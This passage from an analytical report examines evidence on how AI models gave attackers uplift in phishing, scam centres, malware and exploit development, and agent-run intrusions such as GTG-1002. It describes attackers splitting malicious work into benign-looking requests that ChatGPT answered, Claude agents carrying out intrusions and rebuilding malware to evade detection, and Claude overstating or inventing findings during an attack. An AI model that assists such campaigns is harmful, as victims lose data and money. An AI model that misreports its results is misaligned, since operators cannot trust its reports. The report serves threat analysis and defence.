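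| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff | 10.0% (tailored); 3.7% (generic) | 24.2% (tailored by an expert); 4.1% (generic) |

Click rates from different tests are hard to compare because a student who has signed up for marketing emails will treat the same message differently from an employee who has just had a phishing warning. Comparisons within one test are safer, and the Braunschweig test is large enough to separate the effects of good writing from those of good research.

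In the study by Czybik and colleagues, GPT-4o's generic email did no better than the old password-reset message, so good writing alone added nothing. The researchers say that tailoring the emails almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect, because the tailored emails went only to people with a public web presence, while most of the generic ones went to people without one. As a check, they also sent generic emails to a few hundred people who did have a web presence. About 7 per cent of them clicked on GPT-4o's version and 5 per cent on the password-reset message. The click rate for tailored emails was about one and a half to two times as high.

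The human expert had a higher success rate than the models, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, but needed almost 12 hours to prepare the batch. The models' emails drew 330 clicks and cost less than three cents each. At the expert's success rate, a person would have to write nearly 1,400 emails to get as many clicks, which would take about 160 hours. Compared with an expert writing by hand, the models therefore provide uplift in volume but have a lower success rate per email. Stronger models would probably narrow the quality gap, because ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models when the researchers tried it on a few consenting people.

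More information about a target did not make the models' emails more effective. Among the third of targets with the longest profiles, about 6 per cent clicked, half the rate of the others. This may partly be because the models tended to paraphrase long profiles into vaguer emails, but people with a large public presence may also be warier.

Other tests inside organisations found that models matched human writers. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which covered about 9,000 employees of a large university, lures written by models worked at least as well as those written by communications professionals. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues tested staff at three organisations for *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (2025). Czybik and colleagues report click rates above 30 per cent in that study, particularly in smaller companies.

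The California test was designed to show harm rather than uplift, and it had no human-written emails for comparison. Twelve of the 108 volunteers clicked, and fewer than 5 per cent of the 268 emails drew a click. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email and may have been more careful than usual. Model-written lures can evidently fool some older people, but the test can't show whether AI made the lures any better.

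### Lures from a China-linked group

In October 2025 OpenAI described a cluster of banned ChatGPT accounts that it called "Phish and Scripts". The operators wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. Their activity overlapped with that of a hacking group already known to the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity, and the email address used to register one account had reportedly also sent phishing emails. OpenAI considered these findings consistent with work for Chinese intelligence.

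The operators got help with malware from ChatGPT and also had it write short, formally polite emails from supposed academics, companies and conference organisers. They asked for Chinese, English and Japanese versions, then for changes of tone, regional vocabulary and references to particular institutions. But they left giveaway mistakes in the emails, such as implausible contact details in the signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* lists similar faults that Volexity found in the group's emails, including invented institutions, unrealistic personas and inconsistent language.

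The operators could write to people in several languages, but they still needed someone who knew enough to catch the errors. They may have lacked that knowledge or thought the emails were good enough. OpenAI concluded that they mainly wanted to speed up existing work, but it does not say how many recipients the lures deceived.

The same operators looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to build target lists from web pages and write a tailored email to each person. The approach resembles that of the Braunschweig researchers, but OpenAI could not tell whether the operators went ahead with it. In late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw government-backed attackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia use models, and writing lures quickly was among the main uses. It had seen no breakthrough in what those groups could do. Among the accounts Anthropic has banned for cyber misuse,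 the share involved in phishing has been falling.

### Scam centres

Fraudsters often need to keep a conversation going for days, so they can use a model for more than writing a single email. In 2025, OpenAI banned scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were for simple tasks like translation, but some were more elaborate. One Cambodian operation invented biographies for investment experts, pasted in what appeared to be targets' replies and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation in character. Another staged a WhatsApp group in which half a dozen fake investors chatted about their trades, after translating the entire discussion from Chinese in a single block.

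The centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. Some of its workers asked about the criminal penalties for online fraud.

Language models can give a scam centre much less uplift than they give the people working inside it. Scam centres had cheap labour before they had AI. Heiding and Lermen describe a Reuters investigation into criminals who abducted people, forced them to work in scam centres in Southeast Asia, and made them use language models on their targets. Translation by a model mostly saves the organisation the trouble of finding workers who speak the right language, but it lets a worker who speaks no English deceive an American.

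The most automated case is "Date Bait", a Cambodian operation that OpenAI described in February 2026. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fictitious dating agency, aimed at Indonesian men with expensive tastes. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted anyone who clicked and sent them to the messaging service Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT worked alongside the automated system to press the men to pay for a series of "tasks". Each task cost more than the last, until the scammers demanded a large final payment and blocked the victim. The operation also used ChatGPT to translate between its Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers.

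OpenAI writes that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. But its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggests that they had hundreds of targets at once and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and both may be exaggerated, like those in the Chinese officials' status reports. Even accurate figures would not show what the centre earned before it used AI.

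The same report describes another Cambodian scheme, "False Witness", whose operators posed as lawyers who could recover money for scam victims. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate, sometimes asking for replies in a lawyer's style. They also had it produce forged credentials, such as a New York State Bar Association membership card. Public warnings from the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm confirm that the scheme was real, but the only evidence of victims' losses is again the scammers' own messages.

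### ChatGPT as a scam detector

People also paste suspicious messages into ChatGPT and ask whether they are genuine. OpenAI estimates that they do this millions of times a month, and that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for fraud. OpenAI does not explain in its October 2025 report how it counted either kind of use.

OpenAI's ratio is "up to" three scam checks for each use in a scam, so 3 million checks a month would mean at least a million scam uses. The true number is probably higher than OpenAI's count, because a scammer's translation request can look like anyone else's. The ratio also excludes scammers who use other companies' models.

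The estimate also measures uses rather than harm. A person who checks a text message protects themselves and perhaps their family, while a scammer can send one translated message to thousands of phones. Someone suspicious enough to ask ChatGPT also might not have paid anyway. OpenAI saw ChatGPT correctly identify scams from every operation in the report but gives no error rate. The ratio is evidence that many people use the model defensively, but not that it prevents more fraud than it assists.

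### Delivery, advertising and cash-out

Filters that judge only an email's text do not reliably stop well-written lures from reaching their targets. Braunschweig's commercial email security system flagged just 1 of 3,949 emails from the experiment. The researchers had to exempt their sending server from the spam filter for the test itself, so their click rates do not include any losses from filtering. Language models may make better filters, but results vary. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 of the AI-generated emails from their experiment as suspicious, while GPT-4o flagged only 15 per cent. Claude flagged none of the legitimate emails, but there were only 18, too few to show how it would perform in a busy inbox.

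The sender's identity is harder to fake than the prose, and it was the most common reason for suspicion among Heiding's participants. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), in which people rated emails instead of receiving them unannounced, found that a credible sender reduced suspicion almost as much as personal details did. A model can suggest a plausible name, but the attacker still needs an address or account that recipients and their email systems will trust.

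Scammers who work through social media have to buy or build an audience. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason "Date Bait" attracted victims, and that the choice of distribution method matters to a scam's success however much AI it uses. Models can also help a little with distribution. A Nigerian operation asked ChatGPT how to advertise to wealthy people in Latin America and avoid the platforms' restrictions. But platforms can cut scammers off from victims, as WhatsApp did when it banned the Cambodian investment groups. The scammers then had ChatGPT write messages that blamed a competitor for the ban.

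After a victim clicks on a lure, a spy still needs a working password or access to the victim's computer. Czybik and colleagues recommend measures that limit the damage at this stage, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and restricting what each account can reach. These measures work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the lure.

Heiding and colleagues estimate the expected income from a phishing email by multiplying the payoff from a successful fraud by the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to payment. They assume a payoff of US$136 and, in their middle case, that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to payment. At a click rate of 54 per cent, each email would bring in about $1.70, whether an expert or the AI tool wrote it. The AI version is more profitable because it takes one minute of human time instead of 30, and the researchers calculate that automation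 can raise the profits of large campaigns by up to 50 times.

The weakest number in this calculation is the share of clicks that lead to payment. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for fraud, so they borrowed rates of 0.6 to 7.9 per cent from legitimate online marketing. Over that range, an attacker who first has to build the tool needs about 2,800 to 46,000 targets to break even. The model also leaves out the time needed to extract the money, which may be the main limit on a real gang. If its members can handle only ten payments a week, doubling the number of clicks will not double their income.

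Even when a lure works, a bank can still stop the fraud by declining the transaction. One volunteer who clicked in the California test, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

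## Writing malware and finding software flaws

A lure persuades someone to open a file or visit a page, and malware often carries out the rest of the attack. AI developers and Google have published cases that show where models help with writing malware, but the cases seldom show how much difference the help made.

### What developing malware involves

A malware developer first decides what the program should do, such as copy saved passwords or encrypt files for ransom. The developer then has to write and test code that works on strangers' computers. The developer also has to keep changing the program to avoid detection, because security companies update their products when they find new samples. Finally, the program has to reach the victim's computer through a lure, a stolen password or a software flaw.

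In public cases, models have mostly helped write and debug code, which is also what ordinary programmers use them for. Criminals rarely lack ideas, since they have decades of older malware to imitate. When models have helped deliver malware, they have mostly helped create lures.

Some attackers also use models to avoid detection. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Russian-speaking spy whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised his or her malware, and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders write them. This spy was already experienced, so the models mainly made the work faster. Anthropic's findings fit public reports that link the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a long-established Russian state group.

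### What ChatGPT refused and what it answered

In October 2025 OpenAI described three sets of users who had tried to develop malware with ChatGPT: the Russian-speaking developer, the Korean-language cluster and the Chinese-language "Phish and Scripts" operators. Its models consistently refused openly malicious requests but generally answered ones that looked like ordinary programming.

The Russian-speaking developer posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. ChatGPT refused to write a keystroke recorder or exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). It did write and debug components that have legitimate uses, and the developer probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. Many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were chores such as generating passwords in bulk. The developer kept returning to the same code, which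 suggested to OpenAI that the work was ongoing rather than an occasional experiment.

Each account in the Korean-language cluster was used for one kind of task, such as adapting a browser extension or setting up a server. The activity overlapped with a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign.

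OpenAI called the Chinese-language operators' work "technically competent but unsophisticated". The operators discussed fine points of encryption with ChatGPT but protected their malware's communications with a single fixed key. Parts of their code resembled malware that Proofpoint and Volexity had already documented, so they were probably using ChatGPT to support their main development work.

OpenAI found that ChatGPT gave the Russian-speaking developer no capability beyond public sources, and the same was true of the other two groups. All these users seem to have been skilled enough to use those sources, but a beginner might not have been.

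OpenAI's cases include nobody who was clearly in this position, and the refusals may be part of the reason. When a model refuses to supply finished malware but answers ordinary programming questions, the user has to know which questions to ask and how to fit the answers together. An experienced developer loses some time, but a beginner may give up, leaving no malware project for OpenAI to find. The three cases are therefore consistent both with ChatGPT giving beginners very little help and with OpenAI choosing to publish its more serious cases.

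### A ransomware seller with basic coding skills

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a user based in the United Kingdom who apparently did depend on a model. This person used Claude to develop ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. They had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost US$400, a kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from security software cost $1,200. The seller claimed the products were for education and research only.

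Anthropic (2025) described the seller as having "only basic coding skills" when it announced the report. According to the report, the seller appeared unable to write or fix the encryption, the defences against analysis or the low-level Windows code without Claude. The product became more advanced as the seller kept directing Claude.

The inability to fix errors is the most telling of these signs, because many competent programmers save time by asking a model for code they could write themselves, but they can usually repair the result. Readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement here, because the report shows the seller's advertisements but not the seller's questions to Claude. The report gives more detail on North Korean workers who used Claude to hold down remote programming jobs under false identities. It includes reconstructions of their questions, such as how to check whether a programming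 language was installed.

Anthropic names no victims of the ransomware and gives no sales figures. It analysed the software and judged it capable, but did not show that any buyer had used it successfully against a defended network.

If Anthropic is right about the seller's skills, Claude gave the seller a large uplift, from being unable to write ransomware to having a product to sell. Specialists already knew the methods that Anthropic lists, so OpenAI's comparison with public sources would have shown no new capability here either.

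The new product may not have increased the total harm to victims. Criminals were renting out ransomware long before chatbots could write it, and a buyer with $400 could have gone to another seller. The product would add to the harm if it were cheaper, better or easier to obtain than its rivals, or if it attracted buyers who would not otherwise have used ransomware. Anthropic provides no evidence on any of this. The seller might also have resold someone else's ransomware if Claude had not been available.

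Anthropic has better evidence of real use in the case of a more skilled developer, a Russian speaker who understood the inner workings of Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude producing them. The uploads came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a sign that the malware might be in active use. Developers sometimes upload their own malware to see whether scanners detect it, so the uploads do not prove that there were victims.

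### Malware that queries a model

In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases from 2025, people used a model to write malware that then ran without the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reports that Google had found four malware programs that send requests to a model while running.

| Program | What it used a model for | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
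| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands for collecting documents and system information | Seen in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching an infected computer for more passwords and keys | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code to avoid detection | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Scripts for finding, stealing and encrypting files | Experimental |

APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in June 2025. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The program was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it requested commands from an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face and ran them unchecked.

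APT28 surely has programmers competent enough to have written those commands into the malware beforehand. Generating the commands afresh may make the malware harder to recognise, but it also makes the malware dependent on an outside service that can cut off its access. Google does not report that the new design let APT28 steal anything the group could not have stolen with conventional malware.

PROMPTFLUX's developer wanted Gemini to keep rewriting the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but had left the self-updating function switched off. Google concluded that the program could not yet compromise a device or network, and disabled the accounts and other assets associated with it.

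The model does more in PROMPTSPY, an Android spyware program that the security company ESET first identified. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* analyses the program. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini returns instructions for where to tap or swipe. Screens vary between phones and change from moment to moment, so a programmer would struggle to write fixed instructions for all of them. Google disabled the assets associated with the program and found no apps containing it in its official store.

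Gemini may also have helped TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state group also known as MuddyWater, move from publicly available tools to developing its own malware. The group used Gemini for research during this work. Google's November 2025 report describes the change as an evolution in the group's capability but does not estimate how much Gemini contributed. The group also gave Gemini a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and Google used this information to disrupt the campaign. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid the risk of revealing such information to a model provider.

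People with less skill can buy tools with AI built in. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found several products on English- and Russian-language criminal forums that supported more than one stage of an attack, some of them sold by subscription. The group thinks these products lower the barrier for less sophisticated attackers, but its evidence comes largely from advertisements, which don't reliably show whether the tools work. Many of the advertisements also promised much the same functions as conventional attack tools, so a beginner may have gained little by choosing the AI version.

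### A zero-day exploit that Google attributes to AI

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the maker of the software, so even a fully updated system is vulnerable. Finding one usually takes an expert. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attackers were established criminals planning a mass attack together. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser, and it let anyone with a valid password skip the second proof of identity.

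Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini, so it had to infer the use of AI from the exploit itself. The script contained many tutorial-like explanatory notes, detailed help menus and textbook formatting. It also gave the flaw an invented severity score, which normally only a published flaw would have. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit.

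The notes and the invented score are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google also argues that models are good at finding this kind of flaw. The software's developer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which caused no crash or other error that a conventional scanner would look for. A model can read the code, work out what the developer intended and notice the contradiction. A careful human reviewer can do the same, so the type of flaw makes AI discovery plausible but doesn't prove it.

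SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with their use of the exploit. Google also told the software's maker about the flaw, which led to a patch, and says this may have prevented the attack. If the errors stopped the attack instead, the criminals had obtained the rarest part of it, an unknown flaw, but failed at the more ordinary work of making their code reliable. Anyone using the exploit would also have needed valid passwords.

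*AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (Axios, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, as saying there were "probably many more" zero-days developed with AI than Google could trace. This is likely, because Google recognised the exploit by features that a more careful criminal would have removed. A count of known cases therefore cannot measure how common such exploits are.

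Attackers can also do a lot of damage with flaws that are already public, because many organisations are slow to install fixes. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive requests to a model to analyse known flaws and check demonstration exploits. Google believes this gave the group a larger collection of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. APT45 is a state group with trained staff, so the uplift was in volume rather than skill.

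Google published two more reports later in 2026. According to CyberInsider, in September Google had still not seen attackers run a fully automated process that found zero-days and used them against real targets. Attackers were using existing techniques faster and with less supervision. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November Google had found one AI system that exploited flaws without human input, but the software makers had already patched those flaws.

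In September, Hultquist also told ITPro (*We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*) that attackers' operations had benefited from AI. If he is right that all attackers now use it, this benefit will become harder to measure, because there will be no current attackers without AI to compare them with.

### Undergraduates who searched for flaws around the clock

In September 2026 Anthropic described a group, GTG-10007, that came closer to automating the search for zero-days. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One of them had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations at another, QiAnXin.

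The group set up Claude to examine the software in network and security products, suggest possible flaws, write exploits for them and test the exploits on copies of the products in the group's lab. Claude revised each exploit until it worked, and continued the research while the members were away. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Another focused on a major product for detecting intruders, and found several previously unknown flaws that the group confirmed in its lab. The group did this without Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

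Some of the "possible" flaws may not be real or new, because a model can mistake harmless code for a flaw or rediscover one that the manufacturer already knows about. Anthropic does not report that any manufacturer confirmed the findings. The group's lab tests are better evidence than an untested list of possible flaws, but a lab copy may differ from a product in use.

The group targeted about fifty organisations. It broke into an education-technology company and a retailer, and took names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also targeted government organisations in several countries, trying to exploit the types of network and security products it had studied. Anthropic does not connect any successful break-in to a particular new flaw, and the group gained some access through weak or stolen passwords.

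Anthropic calls this an espionage operation, partly because the group also collected military and policy documents of interest to Chinese intelligence. But it does not identify a government client, and it says the members focused their hands-on intrusions on victims in China. The evidence that the group was state-linked is therefore limited.

Whether the students count as low-skill actors depends on the task. They were not novices, since they were studying a relevant subject and one had worked in the security industry. In the RAND trial, they would have ranked with the technical users or possibly above them. But few professionals could find a dozen possible zero-days in a month by hand. If "low-skill" means unable to do the task alone, the students qualify, but so do most experts, which makes the label of little use for a task this hard.

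The students or their colleagues chose the products, obtained the software, built a lab and designed a process that ran unattended. A beginner would have trouble with much of this, and with telling a real flaw from a false alarm. The case is good evidence that a small team with training can do work that once took many more specialists, but it is weak evidence about people with no training. Anthropic gives no figure for how many flaws the members had found before they used Claude. They may have found some, since talented students do find zero-days without AI.

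The same report includes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who may have been closer to a beginner. In spring 2026, this person used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. Unlike the exploit Google found, this one is known to have worked on real victims, giving the hacktivist administrator access to at least four sites. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced attackers, but it does not say what this person could do without Claude or whether the person or the model discovered the flaw.

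## AI agents that carry out parts of an intrusion

Besides malware and exploits, an intrusion requires someone to explore an unfamiliar network, find passwords, move from machine to machine and work out which files are worth stealing. An agent can do this work instead of advising on it, which leaves the person to choose the target and review what the agent finds.

Agents can get a novice past errors that would otherwise end the intrusion. A skilled intruder can usually fix such errors but has time for only a few networks at once, and agents can work on many in parallel. In both cases, investigators see one person attacking a dozen organisations in a month. They can tell whether that person is a novice or a skilled intruder only if they know what the person could do before using agents.

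### An extortion campaign against 17 organisations

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal break in, collected passwords and chose which data to take. It then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from US$75,000 to more than $500,000.

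Anthropic concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of an entire criminal team. Anthropic does not say in its report whether any victim paid. Its staff wrote the report's ransom note and plan for making money from one victim as simulations, so readers cannot judge the criminal's ability from the original exchanges.

The criminal was probably not a beginner. They gave Claude written instructions setting out their preferred methods, including a checklist for each new network. They could have copied the checklist, but Anthropic called them "a sophisticated cybercriminal" in the same announcement that described the ransomware seller as having only basic coding skills. Claude also suggested new ways to hide the campaign's malware when earlier attempts failed, which may have been beyond what the criminal could do alone. But most of the reported gain was in how many victims one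 person could handle.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which people were much less involved. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and named the group behind it GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

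Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, gave some of the reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

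People chose the targets, and Claude did most of the work that followed. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal. Anthropic estimates that each campaign involved perhaps four to six critical human decisions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that a person also directed the final download of the stolen data.

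Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work overall. It inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, and does not define a unit of tactical work. The figure is plausible as a share of time, since the person's share in the two examples was about 1 to 14 per cent. But a scan can take thousands of requests and an approval only one, so neither time nor the number of requests shows how much the attack depended on the person. The estimate also appears to leave out the work people did beforehand to build the software that coordinated the operation. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part.

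Klein also thought that the same work would have taken about ten people. This is one of the few estimates of what a real attack would have taken without AI, but Anthropic does not say how many people GTG-1002 used, so the number of people saved is unknown. An intelligence service can also find ten trained hackers, so AI probably increased the volume of the group's work rather than giving it a capability it had lacked.

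GTG-1002 had Claude test stolen passwords across its victims' internal systems and work out, without human direction, what each password gave access to. This went beyond the NCSC's 2024 forecast of minimal uplift in lateral movement.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to spend time checking its results and know enough to recognise false ones, which a novice might have believed. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but models have improved a lot since September 2025, so the obstacle is probably smaller now.

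### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security researchers thought that Anthropic had exaggerated. UK researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to look for the same attackers in their own networks. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubts that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else can. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes researcher Daniel Card calling the affair "a marketing stunt".

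Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected a political motive. According to The Stack, he told a US senator alarmed by the report that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning that AI companies were using the scare to obtain rules that suited them. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treated the attack as the start of a new era, but pointed out that people had monitored the agents' work.

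In response to the complaint about indicators, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology companies, research labs and others. This let some defenders check the account, but not the public. Anthropic also corrected its summary the day after publishing it. The original text claimed "thousands of requests per second", but Claude had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. That is still faster than a person could work, but hundreds of times slower than first claimed.

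Beaumont was right about the techniques, but Anthropic had itself written that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. The disagreement is over what the model added to those tools. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, said that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done anyway. Claude may have added little to scanning, since scanners have run unattended for decades, but a scanner cannot read an unfamiliar company's database and pick out the records that a spy would want.

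Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use an American company's model, when the company was likely to notice the attack and the group could have used a private model. She suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to see what they could do, but offered no direct evidence. They may instead have found that Claude worked better than the alternatives.

### A Russian espionage group in 2026

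In September 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers ranging from state services to lone individuals had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. One of them was GTG-20006, the Russian operation whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products recognised it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took email from at least eight of them, including a national prosecutor's office, and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

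A person chose each target. Claude then ran commands on victims' computers, collected passwords, moved through networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some routine jobs, such as renewing stolen access, ran without human involvement, and the operators intervened mainly to refine the automated routines. They already had malware for Windows, Android and iPhones and were clearly skilled, so AI mostly made them faster.

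Part of this case has good outside confirmation. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used the networks to send malware to guests, with a particular interest in people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft (2026) described these attacks earlier, in a report on 31 July, and attributed them to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. *Midnight Blizzard Targets Travelers via Captive Portals*, an article in Infosecurity Magazine, notes that the US and UK governments have linked Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft saw AI-assisted operations as early as February.

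Microsoft tracked the campaign through its effects on hotel networks, and Anthropic tracked it through the attackers' use of Claude. The two accounts together leave little doubt that the hotel attacks happened. Their attributions are less independent, because Anthropic says only that its own is consistent with public reporting.

### ShinyHunters affiliates and a lone hacktivist

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding payment not to release it. Anthropic banned several clusters of accounts that it suspects belonged to affiliates, which it tracks together as GTG-50014. The suspected affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging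 to about 200 of its customers, then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

These criminals often gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving customer data, and let it work out how the victim's systems fitted together. Anthropic thinks that in many cases they may not have understood those systems. If so, Claude provided knowledge they lacked as well as doing the work. But Anthropic also calls them "advanced threat actors". One claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that they had broken into and extorted. Another carelessly exposed their own server and passwords. The affiliates' skills evidently varied, and ShinyHunters had already carried out large thefts.

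The French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, worked alone. In spring 2026 this person used Claude in a month-long campaign, run on stolen AI access, against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. About 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, came from a single campaign-management platform.

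The hacktivist combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older breaches and published a search service on the dark web where users could look up supporters of the targeted political movement by name. Agents did much of the reconnaissance and checked one another's findings, and Claude helped write the software. A political activist working alone would once have struggled to do all this in a few months, though this person's earlier skills are unknown.

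| Case | What the operator achieved | What the operator apparently knew beforehand | What Anthropic could and could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Data theft and ransom demands, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations | Probably a lot; supplied their own methods | Saw Claude's work in live intrusions; reports no payments |
| GTG-1002 | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets | A lot; built the coordinating software and checked the results | Saw only the group's use of Claude; confirmed some intrusions |
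| GTG-20006 | Email from at least eight organisations, drone technology, identity records | A lot; had custom malware and experience of espionage | Saw planning and live operations; relied partly on public reporting for attribution |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Bulk data from several companies and their customers | Mixed; often may not have understood victims' systems | Saw thefts in progress; some statements are only the criminals' claims |
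| GTG-50029 | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets and a public search service | Unclear | Saw tools and stolen data; gives no account of earlier ability |

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Some of the strongest evidence comes from files that attackers left exposed. Live Science reports that intruders used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to breach nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The security company Gambit Security counted 195 million stolen identities with tax records, which is more than Mexico's population, so the total probably includes duplicates or people who have died. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit found extensive conversations with Claude about the attack in publicly available material.

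Claude Code executed about 75 per cent of the remote commands, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. This share is close to Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002 and comes from evidence that Anthropic did not control. It weakens Tentler's objection but cannot confirm the details of the GTG-1002 case. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts.

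Accounts of this attack differ on whether one hacker or a small group was responsible, and nobody has identified the people involved. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, examined the intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area. According to its *AI in the Breach*, the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems. Claude identified one server on its own as a valuable target and a gateway towards the equipment that runs the water system. It then tried many passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the intruder had reached the control equipment.

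In this case Claude supplied specialist knowledge that the operator lacked, but not enough for the operator to succeed. The operator may still have been good at ordinary hacking. Dragos wrote that it had not observed autonomous AI compromising and disrupting infrastructure in real attacks. Its caution is more credible because it sells protection against such attacks and would benefit from more alarm about them.

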